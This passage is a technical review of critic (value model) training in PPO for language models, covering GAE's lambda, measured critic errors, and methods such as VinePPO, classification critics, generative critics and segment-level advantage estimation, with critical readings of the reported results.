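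The paper's main theorem covers a policy and critic that learn together. A change in the policy changes the values the critic should predict, and the critic's resulting error then distorts the next policy update. In the bound, a factor $1/(1-\rho)$ multiplies all the other errors, and ρ grows with the square of the policy's step size relative to the critic's. At λ = 1, ρ is zero, so a slow critic no longer feeds bias back into the policy through GAE.

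At λ = 1, the theorem still includes three other sources of error: reusing a finite batch, training on responses from an older policy, and clipping. Clipping can make a wrong baseline bias the gradient, because the $-e(t)$ terms cancel only if every candidate token counts in full. Whether PPO clips a token's gradient depends on the sign of its advantage. A wrong baseline can flip that sign and make PPO drop the wrong tokens. Su and colleagues tested this on an eight-step simulated task. With 64 updates per batch, the interaction between critic error and clipping was about five times as large for a slow-learning critic as for a fast one. With 16 updates per batch, no clipping occurred. RLHF runs that take a single step per batch avoid the problem.

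The theorem is of little use for choosing settings for language models. It assumes that the critic can represent the true values exactly, that its loss is well behaved near the best fit, and that the advantages are not rescaled, although many RLHF implementations rescale them. Its basic batch-size term is proportional to the number of possible complete responses divided by $B$, and for text that number is enormous. A second version uses the number of states instead of the number of responses, but when every prefix is its own state, as in text, that number also grows exponentially with length. The experiments are small simulations that check the mechanisms but not the predicted rates.

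## How inaccurate are value models for language models, and can they be improved?

Since 2025, several research groups have measured critics' errors directly, nearly always on mathematics problems with an automatic checker, where the true value of an unfinished answer is the policy's chance of finishing it correctly. An ordinary critic may distinguish easy problems from hard ones fairly well but still be poor at telling a good next step from a bad one. Several methods make critics more accurate, but the policy has usually improved less than the critic.

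### Why the prediction is hard

A critic has to estimate the value of unfinished text in a single forward pass. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the correct value of a half-solved Sudoku depends on whether the grid can still be completed, and finding that out means solving much of the puzzle.

The training data are also limited. A response of 2,000 tokens gives the critic 2,000 prefixes but only one reward, so every prefix has the same target. A critic can lower its loss by recognising the response, or just the problem, and predicting nearly the same value throughout. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls this value flattening. The paper reports it in Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, and in a small artificial decision problem. It finds that the flattening gets worse as the number of possible states grows, and proposes training the critic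 on only some positions in each response to reduce it.

The value model's target also changes during training, because the value of a prefix is the chance that the current policy succeeds from there, and every update changes the policy. Since value depends on the policy, a strong model isn't automatically a good critic. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, told GPT-5 the size and average success rate of Qwen3-8B-Base and asked how likely it was to complete various partial solutions correctly. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.129, against 0.051 for an 8-billion-parameter critic trained on the policy's actual results.

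### Measuring the true value

Nobody can compute the true value exactly, but anyone who has the policy can estimate it. The method is to feed the same prefix back to the policy, sample $K$ independent continuations, score each one and take the average:

$$\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R^{(k)}.$$

With a 0-or-1 reward, the Monte Carlo estimate of a state's value is the fraction of sampled continuations that succeed. If the true chance of success is $p$, the estimate from $K$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. At $p = 0.5$, that is about 0.03 for 256 continuations and 0.125 for 16.

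With 16 continuations, noise in this reference adds as much as 0.016 to every critic's mean squared error, even a perfect critic's. On average, this doesn't change the difference between two critics' errors, but it makes the percentage improvement of one over the other look smaller than it is.

By this measure, PPO critics often do badly. *Hista and Numca* (2026) built a benchmark of such reference values from several kinds of reasoning task, and found that the critic's estimates regularly collapsed to something like a simple, uninformative baseline. In *Trust the Critic More* (2026), the critic's prediction for a prefix differed from the average reward of 16 continuations by 0.211 on average. The same paper reduced the error to 0.065 by letting the critic read up to 10,000 tokens of each continuation and averaging its 16 later predictions. However, that figure understates the critic's error,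 because the average used a continuation's actual reward where there was no such prediction. This applied to all 16 continuations in 91 of the 256 groups, making the error for those groups zero by construction.

*TPPO* (2026) tests changes in value the same way, by comparing the change in the critic's prediction between two points in a response with the measured change. At λ = 1, if the prediction rises where the true value falls, the later point gets the smaller advantage when it should get the larger one. Like any baseline error, this misplaces credit within a single response but does not bias the gradient.

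### Ranking the next step

When λ is below 1, the bias depends on how the critic's error differs between alternative continuations of the same text. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *VinePPO*. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems with a checker, divided the solutions into short reasoning steps, and measured the true value at each step with 256 continuations. They then sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the step with the highest true value. The critic's accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing for most of training and improved only slightly.

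The same critic scores much better on other measures. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose to 65% during training. Its explained variance, computed against the measured true values so that a perfect critic would score 1, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. A critic can score this well and still rank five continuations of one sentence poorly if most of the variation in value is between problems, or between solutions that are nearly finished and solutions that have already gone wrong.

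Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, so many of the five-way comparisons must have been close. That probably doesn't fully explain the value model's poor accuracy, because averaging only nine sampled continuations identified the best step with high accuracy in the same test.

The critic's error also increased over the course of the response, even though the outcome becomes more certain towards the end. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that critics memorise the openings of solutions, which resemble the training data, and generalise poorly to the more varied text that follows.

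### Sampling continuations instead of predicting

Their method, VinePPO, drops the critic. At each boundary between reasoning steps it samples nine continuations from the current policy and averages their rewards. Every token in a step then gets the same advantage,

$$\hat A = r + \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_{\text{before}}).$$

This estimate has the form of GAE at λ = 0, the setting most exposed to bias from a learned critic. Here it is unbiased even with one continuation, because the sampling errors average to zero whichever step the policy took. The extra continuations are used only to estimate values, not to train the policy.

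VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other baselines with both models in the study, including the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath, and on both MATH and GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. Accuracy rose as the number of continuations went from one to three to nine.

PPO and VinePPO differ in how they use value estimates as well as in how accurate those estimates are, though Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the whole gap between the methods to accuracy. Tuning had selected λ = 1 for PPO, so its critic was only a baseline and each advantage contained the outcome of one sampled ending. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 both before and after a step. At λ = 1, PPO's advantage has a variance of 0.25 even with a perfect critic. VinePPO's advantage is the difference between two independent averages of nine sampled outcomes, so its variance is 2 × 0.25/9, or about 0.06.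 This lower variance probably explains part of VinePPO's lead.

The sampling lengthened a training step from 312 to 583 seconds with the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 80 to 380 seconds with the small one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH about 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller, because it needed far fewer steps. It also saves the 112 GB of memory that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser occupy.

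But these responses had a limit of 1,024 tokens. A longer response has more steps and longer continuations, so the computation needed for sampling grows roughly with the square of the length. Shan and colleagues estimated it for responses averaging 2,048 tokens, with 120-token steps and four continuations per step. Their figures imply 34 sampled tokens for every token the policy trains on, and 4.3 times the computation of PPO per update.

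### Training the critic by classification

*Start Classifying* (2026) changes only the critic's output layer and loss. The new critic outputs a probability $p_i$ for each of 101 bins covering the range from −0.1 to 1.1, rather than a single number fitted by squared error. Its prediction is the average of the bin centres $z_i$, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if 30% of the probability is near 1 and 70% is near 0, it predicts about 0.3.

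For a reward of 1, the training target $q$ is a narrow bell curve around 1 that covers two or three bins. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the output:

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{101} p_i(s)\,z_i, \qquad L = -\sum_{i=1}^{101} q_i \log p_i(s).$$

The method is called HL-Gauss, for histogram loss with Gaussian targets. GAE and PPO receive only the single number $\hat V$, so the rest of the algorithm stays the same. With unlimited data, squared error would also lead to the true chance of success, but the paper argues that classification gets closer to it in practice.

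To check this, the study took 7,680 prefixes from attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and sampled 256 continuations from each. The squared-error critic rated likely failures too high and likely successes too low, while the classification critic stayed close to the true value across the range. Where the true chance of success was below one half, the Brier score (a squared-error measure for probabilities; lower is better) was 0.296 for the squared-error critic and 0.121 for the classification critic. A critic that always predicted 0.5 would have scored 0.25 or better there. Over all prefixes, the classification critic's score was 19% better than the squared-error critic's.

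The paper also compares the average advantages of correct and incorrect responses. After 300 training steps, these were +0.227 and −0.597 with the squared-error critic, and +0.458 and −0.466 with the classification critic. *Start Classifying* presents the second pair as the healthier signal because it is balanced, but this reasoning is doubtful. When a critic is right on average, its positive and negative advantages cancel over all responses, so their average sizes should be equal only if half the responses are correct. Balance also doesn't show that a critic is accurate, since one that always predicted 0.5 would have advantages of ±0.5.

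The same figures show how far each critic separated correct responses from incorrect ones. These runs used λ = 1, so the advantage is the reward minus the prediction. The squared-error critic therefore predicted an average of 0.773 for correct responses and 0.597 for incorrect ones, a gap of 0.18. The classification critic was better calibrated but separated the two groups less on this measure, with averages of 0.542 and 0.466, a gap of 0.08.

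The policy did improve. The next table gives averages over five competition sets for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first column of results is the accuracy over 256 attempts per problem, and the second is the share of problems solved at least once in those attempts.

| Critic's output and target | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Two outcomes, right or wrong | 15.5% | 45.7% |
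| 101 bins, all weight on the nearest bin | 14.9% | 43.6% |
| 101 bins, weight split between the nearest two | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| 101 bins, bell curve | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The third and fourth rows are a reason for caution about the bell curve's 2.9-point lead over squared error. With λ = 1 the only targets are 0 and 1, and on this grid both lie close to the centre of a bin. Splitting the weight between the nearest two bins therefore moves only about 8% of it, yet the average accuracy differs by 2.7 points. A change that small is unlikely to have so large an effect, so runs of the same method may well differ by a point or two through luck.

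The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because the classification critic also did better in every other test. It raised average accuracy from 15.3% to 17.2% with Qwen3-4B-Base, from 37.5% to 39.2% on mathematics with a code tool, and from 44.9% to 47.1% on questions that require a search engine. The larger output layer is a tiny part of the network, and training steps take about as long as before. Venkatraman and colleagues, who train their critics with the two-outcome loss, saw a small improvement over squared error in early experiments.

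### A critic that writes before it predicts

A one-pass critic may also face a limit that a better loss cannot remove. A transformer performs a fixed number of sequential operations in each pass, however difficult the text. Drawing on complexity theory, Shan and colleagues note that for some families of decision problems, computing the value function is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. A transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which most theorists believe is smaller than the class of polynomial-time problems. Writing out intermediate steps lifts this restriction. The theorem concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show that judging a partial solution in school mathematics is one of the hard cases.

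Their experiment provides more direct evidence. They froze Qwen3-8B-Base so that the critics' target would not change, then trained one-pass critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, using ten random seeds for each size. The test set had 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, with 16 continuations for each prefix. The largest critics were hardly more accurate than the smallest, and the error varied sharply between seeds. A changing policy therefore cannot be the only reason accurate critics are hard to train.

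As an alternative, Shan and colleagues propose GenAC, a critic that generates text. It reads the problem and the partial solution, writes about 300 tokens of analysis and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which is converted to a value between 0 and 1. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average reward. The critic first learns to imitate analyses written by GPT-5, then trains by reinforcement learning with the reward $1 - (R - \hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is its prediction. The expected reward is highest when $\hat v$ equals the true chance of success.

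With the policy still frozen, the generative critic's error fell steadily with model size and varied much less between seeds than the one-pass critic's. On problems like those in training, its mean squared error was 0.053, against 0.067 for the one-pass critic, a reduction of 20%, or up to 26% after allowing for noise in the reference. The gap was wider on less familiar material, where the generative critic scored 0.025 against 0.052 on AIME 2024 and 0.030 against 0.058 on graduate-level science questions. It was also better at ranking, picking the best of eight next segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the one-pass critic and 12.5% for guessing.

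Shan and colleagues then trained the policy with each kind of critic at λ = 1. The one-pass comparison is VC-PPO, the method of Yuan and colleagues, which trains the critic before the policy starts to change. These are the final accuracies, averaged over three runs for GRPO and VC-PPO and from a single run for GenAC:

| | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH 500 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | Average |
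|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.1% | 69.0% | 87.3% | 22.3% | 53.1% | 43.0% | 50.0% |
| VC-PPO | 26.2% | 71.3% | 88.0% | 22.0% | 53.9% | 43.8% | 50.9% |
| GenAC | 30.0% | 74.5% | 87.5% | 21.9% | 54.2% | 43.3% | 51.9% |

GenAC scores about one point higher than VC-PPO, and 0.7 points higher than the best of the three VC-PPO runs. Almost all of this lead comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On the other four sets, the two methods score within half a point of each other. The critic clearly became more accurate, and the policy probably benefited, but one run of GenAC is not enough to tell by how much.

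Shan and colleagues estimate that GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per update as PPO. All the methods ran for 200 updates. Over the whole run, including the critic's preparation, GenAC used about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO. Predicting values at fewer points in each response, or training the critic on only some of its analyses, would reduce GenAC's computation.

### Giving the critic the answer

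The critic is needed only during training, so it can read information the policy never sees. At λ = 1, giving the critic a reference answer or separate responses to the same prompt leaves the gradient unbiased, because neither depends on the current token once the prefix is known. An error message from running the response's own code may depend on that token, so it could bias the gradient. When λ is below 1, errors in the critic's predictions at later tokens can also bias the gradient, whatever information the critic reads.

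A critic may predict the value better when given a reference answer or a set of separate responses, because comparing a partial solution with a known answer is easier than solving the problem. Neither input changes the true value, so an ideal critic could do without both. The problem already determines its answer, and the separate responses don't affect how the current one turns out.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested such critics at λ = 1 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and automatic rewards. The critic received the correct answer for Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, and the solved grid for Sudoku. For CodeIO, where the model has to work out a program's input or output, the critic received three other responses and their rewards.

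In every setting, the informed critic explained more of the variance in reward than an ordinary critic, and the policy trained with it earned more reward during training than policies trained with an ordinary critic or a group average. The improvement over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, where explained variance rose most, and smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight responses per prompt, where it rose least. This is some of the clearest evidence that better value predictions lead to a better policy, although it comes from two or three seeds per task and rewards on the training tasks.

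TETHER, a method from the same researchers, mixes the group average with an ordinary critic. It did better than the critic alone on all four tasks they tried, but worse than the group average on Sudoku, where the fitted mixture relied most on the critic. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poor critic slowed the policy's learning early on, and that the setback compounded. If so, a critic's early errors may hold the policy back even if the critic is accurate by the end of training.

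The extra information adds little to the compute a critic needs, but the critic itself requires a lot of hardware. Runs with a critic used four machines on Reasoning Gym and six on Sudoku, compared with two and four for runs that used the group average. Each machine had eight H200 GPUs. The comparison between the two methods held the number of responses equal but did not account for the extra hardware.

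Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found a risk in showing the critic the reference answers. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only 1,460 mathematics problems, all of which it could already solve. Giving the critic the answers sped up training and raised explained variance, but accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data, peaked sooner and then declined. A more accurate critic helps the policy fit its training problems, and on a small set that can mean overfitting sooner. With 40,300 training problems, the answers improved both training speed and AIME accuracy. Official solutions, which existed for only 7,300 of the problems, gave a smaller gain.

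### The critic's range and its training target

Some errors have simpler causes. The usual output layer can produce any number, even when the reward is always 0 or 1. In their small test, at λ = 0.99, Qi and colleagues saw predictions well outside that range and unstable training. They fixed this by passing the network's output $z$ through a function that cannot leave the range of possible rewards:

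$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan z\right).$$

Another fix is to train the critic on the final reward instead of the common target, which adds the critic's old prediction to the GAE advantage. At λ = 0.99 and 1,000 tokens from the end of a response, the reward has a weight of less than 0.0001 in the common target, and the rest comes from the critic's earlier predictions. Explained variance against this target quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. When Qi and colleagues switched to the final reward, training became steadier and faster. A reported explained variance near 1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the target.

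The full recipe, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), also stops rescaling the advantages within each batch. Advantages shrink as a policy approaches its best performance, and dividing them by their small standard deviation would magnify what is mostly noise.

On the larger set of problems, BPCO had higher explained variance and better AIME 2025 accuracy than a strong earlier critic recipe. It also beat a group baseline that sampled 16 responses per prompt, while BPCO sampled one response for each of 16 times as many prompts. BPCO beat the group baseline on one 30-billion-parameter model and roughly matched it on another. Removing the bound on predictions lowered accuracy noticeably, but restoring the rescaling made a modest difference. The bound needs no extra computation or memory, but BPCO still needs both for its critic, and comparing methods by number of responses leaves this out.

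### Rewards without a checker

VinePPO, *Start Classifying*, GenAC, Le Critique and BPCO were all tested mainly with automatic checkers, and none was tested with a reward model trained on human preferences. The closest test to this is an experiment by Qi and colleagues on open-ended prompts, in which a frozen 4-billion-parameter language model scored each response against a written rubric. BPCO learned faster than the earlier critic recipe and the group baseline, although the group baseline eventually caught up. Showing the critic the rubric raised the critic's explained variance but did not improve the policy.

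These methods would need some adjustments for ordinary RLHF. Sampled continuations work with any kind of reward, but the reward model has to score every one. The bounded output and the 101 bins require a known range, while a reward model's scores have an arbitrary scale and often no fixed limits. Many requests, such as one for a poem, have no reference answer to give the critic. If there is a KL penalty, the return for each sampled continuation has to include its penalties as well as its final score.

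## How much should GAE rely on the critic in a long response?

At the common default of λ = 0.95, GAE gives most of its weight to the next 20 or so tokens. In a response of thousands of tokens, the advantage of an early token therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions. Recent recipes train the critic at λ = 1 so it learns from actual rewards. For the policy, they use either λ = 1 or a value slightly below it, and experiments have given conflicting results on which is better.

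### How far the final reward reaches

Suppose the only reward, $R$, comes at the end of the response, and $n$ more tokens follow token $t$. The GAE advantage is then

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^n R + (1-\lambda)\left[V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda V(s_{t+2}) + \dots + \lambda^{n-1} V(s_{t+n})\right] - V(s_t).$$

The reward's direct weight, $\lambda^n$, falls quickly with distance:

| | 100 tokens before the end | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
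|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 | 0.006 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | effectively 0 |
| λ = 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| λ = 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

With a correct critic, giving the final reward a tiny direct weight loses nothing. Suppose the 300th token of a 1,000-token response raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, no other token matters until the last, and the answer is right. A correct critic's prediction rises by 0.4 at the 300th token, so that token gets its full credit at any λ. The reward adds only the last 0.1, which is due to chance. One in ten responses from the same point fails and ends with −0.9 instead, so the average is zero.

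Now suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at every token. Every TD residual is zero except the last, which is 0.5. The 300th token's advantage estimate is then 0.5 at λ = 1, about 0.25 at λ = 0.999, 0.0004 at λ = 0.99, and almost zero at λ = 0.95.

A low λ is still attractive because it greatly reduces noise. Suppose the critic is correct and a response has an even chance of success, with the outcome becoming clear gradually over 1,000 tokens. The first token's advantage estimate has a variance of 0.25 at λ = 1 and about 0.003 at λ = 0.95, roughly a hundredth as much.

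### An early case for λ = 1

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) trained Llama-7B with PPO and a learned reward model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward during training was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased.

They argued that reinforcement learning usually needs a lower λ because it starts from a random or weak policy, which makes the gradients very noisy. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, so they expected the noise to be manageable and saw no reason to accept bias to reduce it further.

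In their wider comparison, PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping also did better than ordinary PPO. GPT-4 preferred the Llama model's answers to the dataset's own preferred answers 52.3% of the time, against 32.0% for ordinary PPO. With Pythia-6.9B, the figures were 36.4% and 29.2% on dialogue, and 70.4% and 67.6% on summaries. Removing clipping alone made little difference in their tests, so the improvement more likely came from λ.

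But the responses were short. In the Llama dialogue runs they averaged 39 tokens at λ = 1 and 17 with ordinary PPO. At λ = 0.95, the reward has a direct weight of 0.14 even in the advantage estimate for the first token of a 39-token response, so the experiment never reached lengths at which that weight becomes negligible. The short PPO answers may be due to critic error, since training with λ below 1 favours stopping early if the critic's values for unfinished text are too low, but Ahmadian and colleagues did not check this.

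A survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, finds that nearly all methods for language models also rely on full returns and that bootstrapping remains largely unexplored. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against lowering λ because doing so adds bias. *Back to Basics* did not test whether a better critic would change the ranking, but later experiments on long mathematical answers tested this.

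### Repairing the critic for long answers

Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using PPO, with λ = 0.95 and a critic copied from a reward model. A checker gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model's responses became shorter, and it scored only 5.6% on AIME problems. Yuan and colleagues trace the failure to two faults in the critic, and their method VC-PPO (Value-Calibrated PPO) corrects both.

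A critic copied from the reward model predicts values that are too low for unfinished text, even before its own training starts. The reward model is trained to score a response only at its final token, so it never learns what to output partway through, and it tends to score incomplete text lower.

VC-PPO corrects this by value pretraining. Before training the policy, it freezes it, samples responses from it, and trains the critic on the actual rewards until the critic's loss and explained variance settle. The loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the quick phase as the critic finding the right range and the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens help. Stopping after the quick phase would miss much of the benefit. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They attribute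 the drop at 150 steps to overfitting, though it could also be chance.

The other fault arises during training, when the critic's target is the GAE advantage plus its old prediction. At λ = 0.95 and 1,000 tokens from the end, that target is essentially an average of the critic's own predictions for the next few dozen tokens. A critic that predicts 0.5 everywhere gets a target of 0.5 at that position whether the response succeeds or fails. Its loss there is close to zero, so training does little to correct the error.

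Corrections to the critic's values have to spread backwards from the end of the response. If the critic stored a separate value for every position, each round of training would carry a correction back roughly 20 tokens, so an 8,000-token response would need hundreds of rounds. A neural network shares its weights across positions, which can speed this up but can also spread errors to positions where the critic was right. The training target also keeps changing because it depends on the critic being trained. Yuan and colleagues point out that this kind of training tends to be unstable.

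Their remedy is decoupled GAE, which uses one λ for the critic's target and another for the policy's advantages. At λ = 1, the critic's target is the final reward, which is noisy for any single response, but the critic fits the average over many responses. The policy can keep a lower λ to reduce the noise in its gradient. Any remaining critic error can still bias that gradient, because decoupling only keeps the critic's errors out of its own training target.

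With the critic pretrained and its λ fixed at 1, Yuan and colleagues varied λ for the policy alone. The table gives accuracy on AIME, on a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA, and on Codeforces programming problems:

| λ for the policy | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% | 48.1% | 11.7% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% | 48.7% | 12.8% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% | 48.3% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 46.9% | 8.4% |

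This is the opposite of the result in *Back to Basics*. At λ = 0.95 the reward has almost no direct weight on tokens before the last hundred, so the critic's predictions must have contained useful information about those earlier tokens. The gap of about 12 points on AIME between λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 is large, although the table seems to report one run per setting.

These runs allowed 8,000 tokens of context, and GRPO reached 35.8% on AIME in the same setting. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%, but the two scored nearly the same on GPQA and Codeforces.

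Yuan and colleagues also report that VC-PPO without decoupled GAE scores 29.4%. Its AIME and GPQA scores are identical to those in the bottom row of the table, so they probably set λ to 1 for both networks in this comparison. If so, it measures how much the policy gains from a lower λ, not the harm from training the critic on its own predictions.

### Scaling λ with the length of the response

A fixed λ has a different effect on short and long responses. At 0.95, the first token of a 20-token answer still gives the reward a weight of 0.38, while at 2,000 tokens the weight is zero for practical purposes. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, set λ separately for each response. GAE's weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, a measure of how many tokens ahead the estimate reaches. Making that sum a fixed fraction α of the response length $H$ gives

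$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha H, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* calculates that the reward's direct weight is therefore about $e^{-f/\alpha}$ when a fraction $f$ of a long response remains, whatever the response's length. The weight is smallest at the first token, where it is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$. The last column below gives the variance of the first token's advantage in the earlier example, where the critic is correct and the outcome becomes clear gradually over 1,000 tokens.

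| α | λ for 1,000 tokens | Reward's weight halfway | Reward's weight at the first token | Variance at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.013 |
| 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.061 |
| 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| No bootstrapping (λ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

At α = 0.5 the reward keeps some direct influence everywhere, and a good critic could still remove three quarters of the noise.

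*VAPO* used α = 0.05, which is surprisingly low. The paper motivates its formula for λ by noting that 0.95 to the power of 100 is effectively zero, but with α = 0.05 the reward has even less weight than that at the first token of every long response. The formula also sets λ below 0.95 for responses shorter than 400 tokens. The change matters near the end of long responses. At 8,000 tokens, λ is 0.9975, so the reward keeps more than a third of its weight for the last 400 tokens, compared with the last 20 at λ = 0.95. The first half of the response still depends on the critic.

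The formula makes λ depend on the final length, which is unknown when the policy chooses a token. With a fixed λ and a correct critic, the residuals after that token average to zero. If long responses fail more often than short ones, the length-adaptive λ gives the later residuals of failures more weight than those of successes, and the average is no longer exactly zero. The advantage estimate would then be somewhat biased even with a perfect critic, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

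*VAPO* trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a checker and removed its components one at a time. These are the results on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60% |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45% |
| Without a separate λ for the critic | 33% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| Standard PPO | 5% |

Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61%, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The two fixes to the critic mattered more than the choice of λ for the policy. Results dropped by 27 points without a separate λ, which is also the best evidence that training a critic on its own predictions does harm.

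The 15 points credited to length-adaptive λ are harder to interpret, because the alternative was presumably a fixed λ of 0.95, the setting *VAPO* attributes to VC-PPO. In a 10,000-token response, a fixed λ of 0.998 would have reached as far ahead as the adaptive one. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the benefit of adapting λ from the benefit of raising it.

Qi and colleagues compared λ = 0.99, λ = 1 and a length-adaptive λ on their small set of mathematics problems, using a checker. λ = 0.99 was unstable until they repaired the critic, so how low λ can safely go depends on the critic. After the repairs, λ = 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked and then declined. With λ = 1, accuracy did not decline, but training was slower. The length-adaptive λ, with α = 0.4, gave the best compromise, training faster than λ = 1 and overfitting less than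 λ = 0.99.

Very light bootstrapping may hardly differ from none. In the simulated control tasks of *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, very light bootstrapping (α = 1.5) and no bootstrapping (λ = 1) scored within 0.004 of each other at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Heavier bootstrapping did change the scores, and whether it helped depended on the batch size.

### Bootstrapping only between segments

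Raising λ is one way to rely less on the critic. Another is to use its predictions at fewer places. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, cut each response into segments and apply λ only at the boundaries:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t\,\hat A_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if the next position is a boundary,}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

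The weights are equal within a segment, so the critic's predictions there cancel, except for the baseline $V(s_t)$. The reward's direct weight now depends on the number of boundaries before the end rather than the number of tokens. If there is one boundary every 50 tokens, a token 1,000 places from the end has 20 boundaries after it. At λ = 0.95, the reward's direct weight in that token's advantage is about 0.36 instead of almost zero.

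A boundary falls wherever the policy chose a token it had given a probability below 0.2. Gong and colleagues reason that such surprising tokens often mark a new step in the argument. Another reason to skip highly predictable tokens is that they can barely change the true value. The value before a token is the probability-weighted average of the values after each possible choice. If the chosen token had a probability of 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, it cannot change the true value by more than 0.01, so any larger change in the critic's prediction is an error.

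The experiments trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with a checker and a pretrained critic, and allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The length-adaptive version used α = 0.2.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | BeyondAIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.42% | 27.50% | 74.10% | 15.31% | 38.08% |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 34.79% | 29.17% | 74.85% | 16.25% | 38.76% |
| PPO, length-adaptive λ | 35.42% | 25.42% | 78.39% | 16.33% | 38.89% |
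| PPO, segments | 38.54% | 30.21% | 77.56% | 17.62% | 40.98% |

The GRPO scores come from step 400, after which its training became unstable, and the others come from step 600. Length-adaptive λ was no better on average than λ = 1, whereas Yuan and colleagues found a clear advantage for a λ below 1. Using the segments added about two points. It also scored higher than GRPO and λ = 1 with 4- and 14-billion-parameter models, and in programming and general science.

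Gong and colleagues then tested the advantage estimates directly. They sampled 32 continuations from the start and the end of stretches of text and took the difference in average reward as the true advantage of every token in between. The segment estimates correlated better with this reference than ordinary GAE did at any λ they tried. The reference advantage is the same for every token in a stretch, which may favour an estimator that works with segments.

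Their theory is less helpful. It assumes that the critic's error can grow exponentially with distance from the end of the response, and proves that a bound on the bias shrinks as segments get longer. But the proof covers only segments of equal length, which did not make training more efficient in preliminary experiments. The largest term in the bound is also the critic's error before the token, which does not bias the gradient because the critic's value there acts as a baseline. The gain probably comes from where the segment boundaries fall. The exact threshold mattered little, since values from 0.05 to 0.9 all beat the other methods on the 4-billion-parameter model.

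### One advantage per turn

When a model works in several turns, for example by searching a shop and reading the results, the turns provide natural boundaries. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats the model's whole message in a turn as a single action. The critic makes one prediction per turn, after the latest message from the environment, and GAE adds up the changes from turn to turn. All the tokens in a message share one advantage, so the method can't distinguish between them.

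With so few steps, λ can be well below 1. Li and colleagues found that λ = 0.9 and a discount of 0.99 worked well for turns. With these values, the final reward in a ten-turn episode reaches the first turn at about 35% of its weight. In token-level PPO they had to keep both parameters at exactly 1, because over thousands of tokens even a slight reduction meant that almost none of the reward reached the early tokens, and training diverged.

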